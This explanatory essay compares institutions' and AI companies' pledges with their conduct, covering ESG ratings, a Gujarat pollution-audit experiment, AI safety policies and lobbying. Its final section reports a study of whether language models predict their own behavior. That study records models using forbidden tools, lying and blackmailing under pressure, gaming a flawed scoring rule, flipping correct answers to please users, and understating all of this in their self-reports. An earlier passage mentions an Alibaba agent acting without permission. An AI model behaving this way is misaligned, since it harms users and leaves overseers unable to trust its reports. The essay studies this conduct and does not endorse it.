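Raghunandan and Rajgopal say companies with more violations received better ratings because ESG ratings mainly reflect how much a company chooses to publish. Several earlier studies had found this, including one of their own from 2022. In that study, companies that voluntarily disclosed information had higher ratings, but ratings had no relation to companies' legal violations or carbon emissions. Another 2022 study, by Ruoke Yang, found a pattern consistent with higher ratings for companies with good press, regardless of their conduct.

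For example, a hypothetical rating agency has a list of 50 items and gives a company one point for each policy, target or figure it can find. Company A has a department that writes a long sustainability report covering 45 of the items. Company B runs cleaner factories but reports on only 15. Company A gets three times the score, although nobody has measured either company's emissions. It would cost company B less to catch up by hiring writers than by installing filters.

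Rating agencies differ in how far they make this mistake. Dammann and Lawrence cite the legal scholar Seth Oranburg, who describes Bloomberg's score as essentially a word count but says Refinitiv tries to measure activity. Still, the signatories did better most clearly on Refinitiv's ratings, despite their worse legal records.

The gap in Refinitiv's ratings narrowed by about 7 points after the signing. Raghunandan and Rajgopal suggest that the agency may have looked more closely at its previous high scorers after critics attacked such ratings. The other companies may also have caught up by publishing more detailed reports, which would have raised their ratings even if their conduct had not improved.

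A high rating that depends on how much a company writes therefore adds little to the company's own claims. Some credit for disclosure is still sensible, since it gives companies a reason to publish even embarrassing numbers. But if the agency adds that credit to its assessment of the numbers themselves and publishes only the total, readers cannot distinguish a frank company with a poor record from a secretive one with a good record. The Future of Life Institute's index has a mild form of this problem because it gives AI companies credit for engaging with its survey.

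### Prepared statements and answers to questions

Greenwashing is when a company claims more environmental virtue than its conduct supports. Much of the research on greenwashing and similar social claims is discouraging. Soohun Kim and Aaron Yoon, for example, found that signing the United Nations' Principles for Responsible Investment made no difference to fund managers' behavior. Luigi Guiso, Paola Sapienza and Luigi Zingales found no link between the values that companies advertise on their websites and the companies' market value, though this is weak evidence of whether the companies live up to those values.

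Sudheer Chava, Wendi Du and Baridhi Malakar got a more encouraging result in 2021 from earnings calls, the regular conferences where executives discuss results with investors and stock analysts. Companies that talked more about environmental topics on these calls later released less toxic pollution, and those that talked more about social topics later received better employee reviews on Glassdoor.

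Raghunandan and Rajgopal suggest that this differs from their own result partly because much of what executives say on such calls responds to analysts' questions. A company writing a pledge can choose the topic, take months over the wording and omit anything awkward. On a call, an executive asked about a particular plant has to answer at once or visibly avoid the question, and the analyst can follow up.

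This explanation is plausible, but Raghunandan and Rajgopal did not test it. Analysts may ask about pollution when they already expect a company to spend money on reducing it. The question would then predict the fall in releases, whatever the executive answered. The two studies also measured different things, and a company can cut its toxic releases and still break labor law. A direct test would check whether executives' prepared remarks or their answers on the same calls better predicted what the companies did next.

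### Auditors who need the next contract

An outside auditor is the usual remedy for a biased self-report. But in most markets the audited company chooses and pays its auditor, so an auditor who reports bad news may lose the client. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested how much this matters in a two-year experiment with the pollution regulator of Gujarat, a heavily industrial state in western India.

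Starting in 1996, factories in Gujarat with high pollution potential had to submit a yearly environmental audit. An auditor visited in each of three seasons, measured pollutants in the plant's wastewater and chimney gases, and sent a report to the regulator. The safeguards were strict on paper. Auditors had to renew their certification every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could decertify anyone who filed false reports.

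The regulator, the auditors and the plants all told the researchers that the reports were unreliable. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, roughly $500 at the time, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the study, cost about 40,000. At the average price, many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements they reported.

The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. Duflo and colleagues chose about half of them at random for a reformed system and left the rest under the old one. The reform had four parts:

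- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept the choice.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, the fee depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeated ones. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

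Near the end of the second year, the colleges also rechecked a sample of plants under the old system, without warning the auditors or affecting their pay. The legal limit for soot and dust in chimney gas was 150 milligrams per cubic meter. Auditors reported that 93% of plants were within the limit, with 73% between three quarters of the limit and the limit. The rechecks found 19% in that band and 59% above the limit.

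Real readings would not bunch so tightly under a legal limit. The auditors seem to have made up figures low enough to pass but not so low that they attracted attention. They also missed some very clean plants, perhaps because writing down a standard figure cost less than measuring. Across all pollutants, the auditors reported about 85% of readings within the limit, but the rechecks found about 56%, so about 29% of readings falsely showed compliance.

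Under the reformed system, that rate fell by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some false reporting continued, with auditors placing 39% of the soot and dust readings just under the limit, where the rechecks found only 14%.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, including 15 of the 34 firms in the second year. These firms reported more violations at plants under the reformed system than at their other plants, so the improvement did not depend on finding more honest auditors. An auditor's general reputation is also a poor guide to the accuracy of its reports, because what these firms reported depended on who had hired them and who might check their work.

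### What the plants did

About six months after the last audit, plants in the reformed group were also polluting less than the other plants, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary from plant to plant). Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance.

Nearly all of the average reduction came from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which could be chance. A few extremely high readings in the comparison group also influenced the result. When Duflo and colleagues capped the most extreme values, the reduction shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. They argue that the extreme readings were genuine, since those plants had records of violations and their other samples were also high.

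The regulator's enforcement habits explain the pattern. When its inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, it threatened closure or cut off the plant's electricity in over 70% of cases. When pollution was less than 1.5 times the limit, it did so in under 10%. An accurate report was therefore a serious threat to a very dirty plant but a minor one to a plant slightly over the limit, and the audits changed conduct mainly where the regulator was likely to act on them.

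The experiment cannot show which part of the reform caused the results, because every plant in the reformed group received every part. There is some evidence that pay for accuracy had an effect, since reported pollution in that group rose by about 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, when the new pay began. But Duflo and colleagues did not introduce the pay at random, so something else might have changed at the same time. Tentative evidence also suggests that an unexpected recheck at a plant under the old system made the auditor more accurate at other such plants.

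They doubt that any single part would have worked alone. Without rechecks, an auditor could collect a higher fee and still invent the readings. Without random assignment, a reputation for leniency would still attract clients. If the fee were too low to pay for laboratory tests, even a randomly assigned auditor would have reason to skip them. A regulator that copied only the cheapest part of the reform could not count on the same result.

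Two years is also a short time, and the colleges might eventually have started to collude with the auditors they were checking. Because auditors arranged their visits in advance, a plant could run its filters on the day and switch them off afterward, much as Volkswagen's diesel cars emitted less in tests than on the road. Duflo and colleagues estimated that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of about $7,300, mainly from cleaner air and water, but they call these numbers far from definitive.

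Research on finance suggests that the conflict of interest extends beyond Indian factories. Duflo and colleagues cite a study by Günter Strobl and Han Xia, who compared two credit rating agencies' ratings of the same companies. The rated companies paid one agency, and investors paid the other. The ratings differed more when the agency paid by the companies stood to lose more business.

### How far this applies to AI companies

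These studies give an evaluator good reason to be wary of an AI company's pledge, but they do not show how much to discount it. The Business Roundtable's statement was so broad that almost any conduct was compatible with it. AI companies have made some more specific pledges, such as a promise to run a named test before releasing a model, and outsiders can more easily catch a company that breaks one. Neither study of the Roundtable tested such pledges.

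Raghunandan and Rajgopal could check the signatories' claims only because federal agencies inspect workplaces and record the penalties. AI companies have no similar history of routine safety inspections, so a company with no recorded violations may be safe or may simply not have been inspected. Until such records exist, evaluators will be tempted to rely on ratings based on companies' own documents, and those ratings would share the weakness of ESG ratings.

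The Gujarat experiment shows that paid auditors can misreport even simple physical quantities, despite rules that threaten them with the loss of their license. AI evaluators are probably susceptible to the same pressure, but the size of the effect could be quite different, because their payment and access terms vary and an evaluator with a public reputation may have more to lose than a small pollution auditor did.

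Rechecks would work well for some AI tests, because a second team can run the same questions on the same version of a model. This is easier than testing a chimney under the same conditions two weeks later. Rechecks are less suited to broader judgments. If one reviewer rates a company's catastrophic risk as "low" and another as "moderate", both may be honest, and there is no legal limit or standard instrument to settle the difference. Paying reviewers to agree with a second opinion might then reward conformity more than accuracy. Random assignment would also need changes. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer appointments where an auditor needs time to learn a client's business, as in financial auditing. The same would presumably apply to a reviewer who has to understand how a company trains and monitors its models.

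Researchers also could not repeat the experiment at the same scale with AI companies. Gujarat had hundreds of similar plants and dozens of audit firms, while the Future of Life Institute's index covers nine AI companies. With so few companies, chance differences between them could easily hide the effect of a reform. Somebody would also have to be prepared to act on the reports. The Gujarat regulator could cut off a factory's electricity, but accurate audits still made little difference to plants that expected only a warning letter.

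## How do AI companies' statements compare with their conduct?

AI companies have made many public promises about safety since 2023, but no inspector routinely checks whether they keep them. Researchers have mostly had to compare the promises with what the companies publish about themselves. This comparison can reveal contradictions, but often not what a company does in practice. Evaluators can get some further evidence from a company's lobbying, the business it turns down and the failures it admits.

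### Eight commitments to the White House

In July 2023 seven AI companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The commitments included testing their models for dangerous abilities, protecting model weights from theft, labeling AI-generated sound and images, and reporting publicly on what their models can and cannot do.

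In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) split these commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has a program to detect insider threats. They searched each company's own publications up to the end of 2024 and gave a point wherever they found enough evidence that the company had done what it promised. Two researchers separately scored all 480 company-indicator pairs, and the whole team then settled disagreements.

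The average score was 53%, or 16 points out of 30. OpenAI came first with 83% and Anthropic second with 80%. Apple came last with 13%, although it had signed only five months before the cut-off. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where they averaged 17% and 11 of the 16 scored nothing. (Wang and colleagues also give this average as 22.9%, but that is too high to fit the other scores they report.)

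A zero means only that the researchers found no adequate document. Apart from the commitment on public reporting, the companies had not promised to publish anything, so a company that guarded its model weights well but published nothing about it would score zero. It would have a legitimate reason not to publish, since a detailed account of its defenses could help a thief.

A company's silence is stronger evidence of inaction on some indicators than on others. The companies had also promised to encourage outsiders to find and report flaws, for example by offering rewards, and eight of them scored zero on that commitment. A company that offers a reward has every reason to advertise it, because a reward that nobody has heard of attracts no reports. A zero is therefore fairly good evidence that the company had no such program, whereas a zero on weight security is much weaker evidence of inaction.

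Points can also mislead. Companies that made no image or audio models got full marks for labeling, which helped raise the average on that commitment to 92%. Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-safety organizations, although Wang and colleagues note that encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. They gave credit for a step toward a commitment even if the company's other conduct worked against it. Every company got the point for reporting its models' capabilities, which companies also do to advertise them.

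The study therefore measures disclosed conduct. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69%, compared with 45% for those that signed in September 2023. The first group may have done more, or it may have had more staff writing about what it did. Ratings of companies' environmental and social records have the same problem. The study also does not show that the commitments changed anything, because there is no comparable score from before the companies signed.

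The two scorers at first disagreed on about a quarter of the combinations. Wang and colleagues attribute this partly to the wording of commitments such as "advancing privacy" and "protecting children", which came with no criteria for fulfilling them. They recommend that future commitments specify what evidence would show completion, and that companies report within six months on what they have done.

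### A report card from a campaign group

The experts who graded nine companies for the Future of Life Institute had a wider range of evidence, including lawsuits, news reports and safety benchmarks. The institute collected this evidence up to June 3, 2026. The experts gave letter grades in six areas, such as risk assessment and governance, and decided for themselves how much each indicator mattered. The institute averaged their grades.

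Anthropic came first with a C+. OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, Meta got a D+, and the Chinese companies Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each got a D-. Elon Musk's xAI, China's DeepSeek and France's Mistral failed. No company got higher than a D+ for existential safety, which covers plans for controlling AI systems that match or exceed human abilities.

One of the institute's main findings is that safety rhetoric "outpaces revealed behavior" at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI, and it concludes that stated commitments are an unreliable guide to what companies do. This finding is the reviewers' judgment rather than a measurement, and the cases it covers differ. The institute describes the three companies' leaders as reassuring, but xAI's founder, Elon Musk, told jurors in 2026 that AI "could kill us all." The gap at xAI is between his warnings and the company's conduct, since the institute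 found no evidence of a meaningful safety team there.

The institute has an interest in the verdict too. It has long campaigned for strong action against catastrophic AI risk, as Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) points out, and several of its reviewers share its concerns. Its chair, Max Tegmark, announced the results by saying that AI companies "are sprinting toward a cliff." One of the 37 indicators is whether a company has endorsed the institute's own 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, so a company can gain a little credit just by agreeing with its evaluator.

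An institute with these views would probably have given low grades to a fairly wide range of conduct, so the overall grades deserve some discounting. Mistral also told Axios that the method penalizes companies like itself, which publish their model weights and leave customers to add safety controls. But some of the index's errors probably favor the companies. The institute acknowledges that it cannot verify what they report and has to assume official reports are true.

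Readers can check many of the index's claims because its appendices list the evidence for each company. One of its most serious charges is that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause development if their models became too dangerous. According to the reviewers, OpenAI's current framework allows it to adjust its requirements if competitors behave differently, and Google DeepMind has in effect voided the pause commitments in its earlier frameworks. Readers can see how Anthropic's pledge changed by comparing successive versions of its policy.

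### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, issued in September 2023, sorted models into levels of danger and set out the safeguards that each level required. Anthropic (2023) committed to pausing the development of more capable models, or delaying their release, whenever its safeguards fell short of these requirements. It also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

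In a footnote about how to measure a model's danger, Anthropic wrote that if other developers' models posed a catastrophic risk, that "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to." The policy had an exception for extreme emergencies, such as a rogue state whose reckless development of AI was about to cause a global catastrophe, and the company could amend the policy with its board's approval. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement responding to the British government's interest in such policies, Anthropic called the commitment to pause "perhaps the most notable aspect" of the policy.

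By May 2025 the exception was much broader. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), version 2.2, still required the company to pause training if its security was inadequate for the model. But a footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its requirements if another developer reached a dangerous level of capability without equivalent safeguards, because Anthropic's models would then add little to the existing risk. In that case the company would also acknowledge the overall danger and press the American government to regulate. This was close to the reasoning that Anthropic had rejected in 2023, and someone who read only the main text would have missed it.

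Version 3.0 took effect on February 24, 2026. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company separated its own plans from the measures that it thought the whole industry should take, and wrote that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally." It now promised to delay development in only two situations, both involving a model powerful enough to make AI research go about twice as fast:

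- Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and there is clear evidence that no competitor is close to having one. It will then delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained.
- There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to having one, has contained the risk. Anthropic will then delay until its own safeguards are at least as good.

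Neither promise applies if several companies are close together and one of them is careless, which is also when Anthropic would lose the most customers by pausing. In other respects the new policy requires more than the old one did: regular risk reports, a published list of safety goals and, in some circumstances, outside review.

Anthropic softened the change a little in April, when it added that it might pause in other cases too. Anthropic writes in the July edition of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, version 3.4, that it "would strongly consider pausing" in those cases, which does not commit it to a pause.

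### The company's reasons and its critics

Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons for the change in a post about the new version. Its tests often could not establish whether a model had passed a danger threshold. For example, its models now passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but it could not show that the risk was high either. Governments had also acted more slowly than it had hoped. One company alone might be unable to achieve some of the safeguards for more powerful models, such as protecting weights against the most capable state hackers.

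In the policy, Anthropic also argued that if careful developers paused while careless ones continued, the careless ones would set the pace and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. It wrote that this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for.

The argument has some merit, since a pause by one company out of five might well achieve little. But Anthropic already had competitors in 2023, when it made the promise without this condition. The argument also depends on Anthropic's belief that the world is safer with Anthropic at the frontier, and any leading AI company would find it convenient to believe the same of itself.

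Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, defended the change in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). A commenter pointed out that he stood to gain from the company's stock market launch through his marriage. Karnofsky wrote that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, but that people could easily have got the impression it was binding itself to pause. He accepted that Anthropic was responsible for that impression. This concession is more persuasive than his defense of the new policy because it reflects badly on his employer.

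Other people had taken the promise more literally. In the *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* discussion on the forum LessWrong, one critic said that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Another said the change broke a meaningful promise on which people had based career decisions. Karnofsky replied that there was probably some truth in such complaints, but that he had seen few specifics about who had promised what. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reported that many outsiders who follow the company closely believe it broke its commitments, and that some of them now consider any AI company's safety commitments worthless.

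### Broken promises, changed minds and vague pledges

A company breaks a promise if it acts against a specific commitment that is still in force. A company that withdraws a commitment before having to act on it has changed its mind. Some pledges are so vague that no conduct would clearly violate them.

By these definitions, Anthropic changed its mind. It amended the policy through a procedure it had described in advance, and did so before reaching the higher danger levels at which the old rules would have been hardest to meet. The critics mostly object to the withdrawal itself and do not argue that Anthropic trained a particular model in breach of the old policy.

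But the critics have a point, because a promise to pause is useful mainly when the company has strong reasons not to pause. Similarly, a flood insurance policy gives customers little real protection if the insurer may cancel it as soon as the river starts to rise, even though cancelling breaks no contract. An evaluator who wants to predict a company's conduct should ask who can release the company from its pledge. If the company can do that alone, the pledge is evidence of what it intends now but only weak evidence of what it will do under pressure.

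The distinction matters more for judging whether the company is honest. Anthropic published the change and its reasons, and it keeps a list of the differences between versions. It says it could instead have defined the higher safeguards loosely enough to comply easily. That would probably have attracted less criticism, so the open revision counts somewhat in the company's favor.

AI companies have also changed their positions on military work. The Future of Life Institute says that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all once banned military uses of their models, then gradually reversed course between 2024 and 2026.

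Several of the White House commitments were too vague to break. The first round also covered only models more powerful than any then on the market, so a company could argue that it had promised nothing about a weaker model. Some recent statements about pausing are similarly weak, because they create almost no risk that the company will have to pause. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, said he would support a pause. The Future of Life Institute observes that every such call depends on competitors in several countries stopping at the same time, and that no company has defined what would start or end a pause.

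Clear breaches are harder to establish, especially when nobody can produce the text of a promise. *Artificial Guarantees*, a list compiled by the campaign group ControlAI, contrasts a pledge by Anthropic not to advance the state of the art with its later claim that a new model "raises the industry bar for intelligence." One critic on LessWrong who had raised the same apparent contradiction with Anthropic's employees said that many of them disputed it, and he himself described the earlier assurances as potentially vague.

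### Lobbying on AI laws

Companies lobby to change what the law will require of them, so their lobbying may reveal more about what they want than speeches about safety do. The Future of Life Institute recorded the positions of the leading companies on several laws and proposals:

| Law or proposal | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union's AI Act | None recorded | Lobbied in 2023 to weaken the rules for general-purpose models | Opposed classifying general-purpose models as high-risk |
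| California's SB 1047 (2024), which would have required safety measures | Raised concerns, then gave cautious support | Opposed | Opposed |
| California's SB 53 (2025), on transparency | Endorsed | No stance on the bill, but urged the state to align with federal and global rules | A trade group representing it opposed the bill |
| Illinois's SB 315 (2026), which includes independent audits | Endorsed | Endorsed | A trade group it belongs to opposed the bill |
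| Federal law overriding state AI laws | Opposed in 2025 | Supported in 2025 | Called for federal leadership |

OpenAI's record is the hardest to reconcile with its public statements. In 2023 its chief executive, Sam Altman, urged the Senate to introduce federal licensing and outside audits. That year the company also lobbied European officials to spare models such as GPT-4 from strict obligations unless someone adapted them for particular uses. In 2024 it opposed SB 1047, arguing that requirements such as third-party evaluations would hinder innovation. In 2025 Altman told lawmakers that requiring government approval would be "disastrous." But in 2026 the company endorsed the Illinois bill, which includes independent audits.

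A company can favor audits in principle and still object to a badly written bill. OpenAI has also argued that separate state rules would slow innovation without improving safety, although its support for the Illinois bill weakens that explanation. It may also have changed its mind more than once. Whatever the reason, Altman's 2023 testimony would have been a poor guide to how OpenAI lobbied over the next two years.

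Conduct by people close to a company is harder to interpret. OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman helped found Leading the Future, a political group that has raised more than $125 million and opposes requirements such as safety testing before release. OpenAI says it does not directly fund any such group. The reviewers also fault OpenAI for opposing SB 53, but the institute's own grading sheet lists no public stance by the company on that bill, only the letter urging California to align with other rules.

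Google's leaders have described AI risk differently. Hassabis said in 2023 that the world must take the risks of AI as seriously as climate change. Sundar Pichai, Google's CEO, said at a 2025 summit in Paris that the biggest risk could be missing out. Google's opposition to safety bills conflicts with Hassabis's warnings but fits Pichai's remark. An evaluator predicting what Google will do about regulation should probably give more weight to Pichai, because he has authority over the whole company. Some of the evidence against Google is indirect because it comes from a trade group, whose positions may not reflect every member's preferences.

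Anthropic's lobbying is closer to what it says in public. It also gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favor limits on AI. But ControlAI accuses Anthropic of lobbying against testing and auditing requirements in California while calling for governments to create them. The institute gives a milder account of SB 1047, in which Anthropic raised concerns, helped shape the final version and then concluded that the benefits probably outweighed the costs. Both accounts could be accurate, because a company can weaken a bill and then support the weaker version.

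The donation was expensive and voluntary, but whether it shows a concern for safety depends on what Anthropic expects to gain from regulation. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, has argued that large AI companies exaggerate existential risks to get rules that keep out smaller competitors. A company that already meets a proposed standard would benefit from a law that forces its rivals to spend money on compliance. The donation is therefore good evidence that Anthropic thinks it can operate under the rules, but weaker evidence of why it wants them.

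### Business that companies gave up

In February 2026, the same week it published version 3.0 of its policy, Anthropic refused the Pentagon's demand for unrestricted use of its model. According to the Future of Life Institute, it forfeited the contract because of concerns about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. Anthropic probably gained some goodwill by refusing, among employees and customers who dislike military work, but it could not have been sure that this would make up for losing a government customer.

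The refusal is therefore better evidence of Anthropic's opposition to such uses than a statement would be. A company with no real objection to them would have had little reason to accept the financial loss. But the refusal is evidence only about those two limits, and it does not show that the company knows much about what its customers do within them. In June a journalist asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about the company's possible role in a strike on Iran that reportedly killed around 120 children. He admitted that he did not know how the military had used the system, but said the use did not cross the company's red lines because a human had made the final decision.

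Anthropic and other developers also gave up sales in 2026, at least for a time, when they judged some of their models too dangerous to release without strong restrictions. But the restrictions are a less convincing signal than the lost contract because they also advertised how powerful the models were.

A halt is not evidence of a company's priorities if the company had no choice. When Anthropic released its model Fable 5 to the public in June, the American government ordered it to suspend access within days, citing national security. An evaluator should also ask whether a company that pauses training had a choice. If a regulator ordered the pause or equipment failed, any other company would have stopped too. If the company stops while its rivals continue, and it could have gone on without anyone outside noticing, the pause is strong evidence that it takes the danger seriously. A short pause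 before a stock sale or a vote on a new law would be weaker evidence, because the approval the company gains might make up for the lost training time.

### Admissions

Companies also publish facts that count against them. OpenAI disclosed in its answers to the Future of Life Institute's survey that outside testing of its model "was only completed after some period of broad internal use." No other company explained how its outside tests related to internal use.

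OpenAI could have avoided this admission, since the survey was voluntary and let companies skip questions. It may have gained a little credit for openness, but the institute's report also recommends that it assess such risks before broad internal use rather than after. Companies that gave no information did not receive that criticism. The admission is credible because it is specific, unflattering and voluntary. It is not evidence that OpenAI is worse than competitors that didn't answer, since they may have done the same thing.

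The reviewers, by contrast, credited Alibaba Cloud with properly handling an incident in which one of its AI agents took actions without permission. They also praised the company for being more open than its peers about its models' tendency to misbehave. Because candor about misbehavior helped the company with these reviewers, its admission shows little about whether it would disclose a larger problem, though it is still useful evidence that this one exists.

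Anthropic's admission that it could no longer make a strong case for low biological risk was unwelcome news for a company that sells its models to the public. But the admission also supported Anthropic's argument that fixed danger thresholds had not worked, which it made in the same post to defend version 3.0 of its policy. Anthropic could have left the admission out, but the post would have been less persuasive.

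Amodei's remark that he did not know how the military had used Claude was less voluntary than any of these, because he was answering an interview question he had not chosen. Declining to answer would have looked evasive, and a false assurance might have been exposed if the military's records ever became public. The remark had no obvious benefit for the company's reputation, so it is fairly reliable evidence of how little Anthropic knew about this use of its model.

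## Do language models' self-descriptions predict what they do?

Outsiders can rarely watch an AI company make the decisions that its pledges cover. Language models are easier to check, because researchers can ask a model how it would behave in a situation, put it in that situation hundreds of times, and count how often it does what it said. Most studies of this kind have found only a weak connection between models' self-reports and their behavior. A few have found a stronger connection, but under conditions that limit how far an evaluator can rely on it.

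### Scoring a model's forecasts

Blandfort and Pawar compared 15 ways of predicting behavior, using nine tests and 12 model entries. Six entries are small or mid-sized models. The other six are three larger models (Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro), each with and without step-by-step reasoning.

Their test in which a user disputes a model's correct answers measures sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user at the expense of the truth. It works as follows:

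1. The model answers 20 multiple-choice questions in each of 57 academic and professional subjects.
2. The model's flip rate for a subject is the share of its correct answers that it abandons when the user objects.
3. Separately, the model forecasts its flip rate for each subject.
4. The researchers compare the forecasts with the measured rates in 23 of the subjects. They used the other 34 to choose the wording of their questions, and they wrote down their main claims before scoring the final 23.

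The main score is the correlation between forecasts and measured rates, a number from −1 to 1. It is 1 if the two rise exactly in step, and about 0 if they have no consistent relationship. Suppose a model abandons 35% of its correct answers in law, 40% in history and 60% in chemistry, but forecasts 5%, 10% and 30%. The forecasts correctly show chemistry as the weakest subject and rise exactly in step with the measured rates, so the correlation is 1, even though every forecast is 30 points too low. Blandfort and Pawar measured that kind of error separately.

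Llama 3.3 70B, a model from Meta, forecast a flip rate of 0% for every subject, so its forecasts did not distinguish the subjects where it was more likely to give in. When the researchers showed it the exact questions, its forecasts reached a correlation of 0.20. Averaging the other models' measured flip rates, with no input from Llama, gave a better prediction, with a correlation of 0.37.

The other eight tests cover factual knowledge, discrimination, exploiting a flawed scoring rule, using forbidden tools under pressure, lying under pressure, blackmail and similar sabotage, and two kinds of conduct by the airline agent. The averages over all models and tests were:

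| Basis for predicting a model's behavior | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Its own forecast, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| Its forecast for AI agents in general, from a similar description | 0.16 |
| Its own forecast, after seeing its measured rates in other situations | 0.19 |
| Another model's forecast, after seeing the same rates | 0.28 |
| Its own forecast, after seeing the exact test questions | 0.24 |
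| Its forecast for AI agents in general, after seeing the exact questions | 0.28 |
| The average of other models' forecasts about themselves, after seeing the exact questions | 0.35 |
| The average of other models' measured behavior | 0.53 |

Models could barely predict their own behavior when given only a description. They did better when they saw the exact questions, but an evaluator who has those questions can usually just run the test.

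### Whose behavior do the answers describe?

A forecast about oneself can be right without showing any self-knowledge. An employee who says she makes more mistakes on night shifts is probably right, but a stranger could have said the same about her, because most people make more mistakes on night shifts. To learn whether she knows anything about herself in particular, an employer would have to check whether her forecast is more accurate than the stranger's.

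Blandfort and Pawar asked a model what it would do in a set of test questions, and also what capable AI agents in general would do. The generic answers predicted the model's behavior about as well as its answers about itself, with correlations of 0.28 and 0.24 respectively. That difference is small enough to be chance, but if the model had useful private knowledge of its own habits, its answers about itself should have been clearly better predictors than the generic ones.

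The average of other models' answers about themselves predicted a model's behavior even better, at 0.35. That comparison is a little unfair, because averaging many forecasts tends to cancel out individual mistakes. In a cleaner comparison, each model's answers had a correlation of 0.27 with its own behavior and 0.25 with the other models' behavior, so they described the other models almost as accurately as the model itself.

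These controls are less informative where models hardly differ. On factual knowledge, nearly all the variation that Blandfort and Pawar could measure reliably was common to the models, since the same subjects were hard for all of them. Even a model with perfect self-knowledge could hardly beat a generic forecast there. But on the airline test, about 97% of the reliable variation was specific to each model. The models' own forecasts were slightly better than generic ones but still poor, and the difference could easily be chance because each model had only seven situations to predict. The models also saw only the start of each airline conversation, and a long exchange is hard to forecast even with good self-knowledge.

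The answers may reflect some self-knowledge. Forecasts based on the exact questions added a little information beyond what other models' behavior predicted, mainly about discrimination and sycophancy. But a model could also achieve this by reading the questions more carefully than the others did, without knowing anything about itself.

A record of a model's past behavior helped other models predict what it would do at least as much as it helped the model itself. Given the same records, Claude Sonnet 4 forecast the models' behavior better than they forecast their own. In a further check, six models each read all six models' records and interpreted their own no better than the others'.

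Larger models' self-reports did not clearly predict their behavior better than smaller models' did. On the four tests that allowed a fair comparison, the correlation between unaided self-reports and behavior was only 0.02 higher for the larger models. The margin of error runs from 0.12 lower to 0.17 higher, so a modest improvement is possible. The researchers queried the models between June and August 2026, and the results may not hold for newer models.

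Observing behavior was not always better than asking. Blandfort and Pawar had another model invent scenarios resembling each test and measured what the tested models did in them. This predicted behavior in the real test at only 0.14 on average, but at 0.56 for blackmail and sabotage. Evaluators who rely on behavior therefore still need test situations close to the ones they care about.

### Denials that every model makes

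Asking models about "you" did make their forecasts more favorable. On the six tests where a high rate is harmful, models' forecasts for themselves averaged 15 percentage points lower than their forecasts for a generic agent. Showing them the exact questions reduced the gap to 9 points. On factual knowledge, where a high rate is good, asking about "you" raised the forecasts instead. Blandfort and Pawar added this analysis after seeing the final results, so it is weaker evidence than their planned comparisons, but the pattern is consistent.

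A model's more flattering answer about itself is sometimes the more accurate one. In the test of exploiting a scoring rule, models could choose an answer they believed was wrong because it scored higher. Their forecasts of their own behavior were on average only 2 points too low, while their forecasts for AI agents in general were 31 points too high. Across all the tests, though, self-reports understated harmful behavior by a wide margin, and the gap reached 42 points for the use of forbidden tools.

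The forbidden-tools test also shows why an evaluator can learn so little from a model's denial. Given a description of the situation, every model predicted that it would never use a forbidden tool. In the final test, every model used one at least once except GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 with reasoning switched on, and the study could not rule out that those two behaved better because they recognized the test. Models that used the tools and models that didn't had made the same prediction, so the prediction has a likelihood ratio of 1.

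The denials became firmer when the question made the misconduct more obvious. Given a vague description of exploiting the scoring rule, Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite predicted on average that it would do so 75% of the time. Its prediction fell to 0% when the researchers spelled out that this meant picking a wrong answer for points.

One explanation is that the models had better information and withheld it, perhaps because of how developers trained them to talk about themselves. Blandfort and Pawar looked for withheld information with the list experiment, which asks a model only for a count of behaviors, so that admitting to any particular one is deniable. They tried this with the six smaller models on four tests, which used about half of the study's forecasting queries. The resulting estimates had a correlation of 0.00 with behavior (margin of error −0.09 to 0.10), so the method did not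 reveal any hidden self-knowledge.

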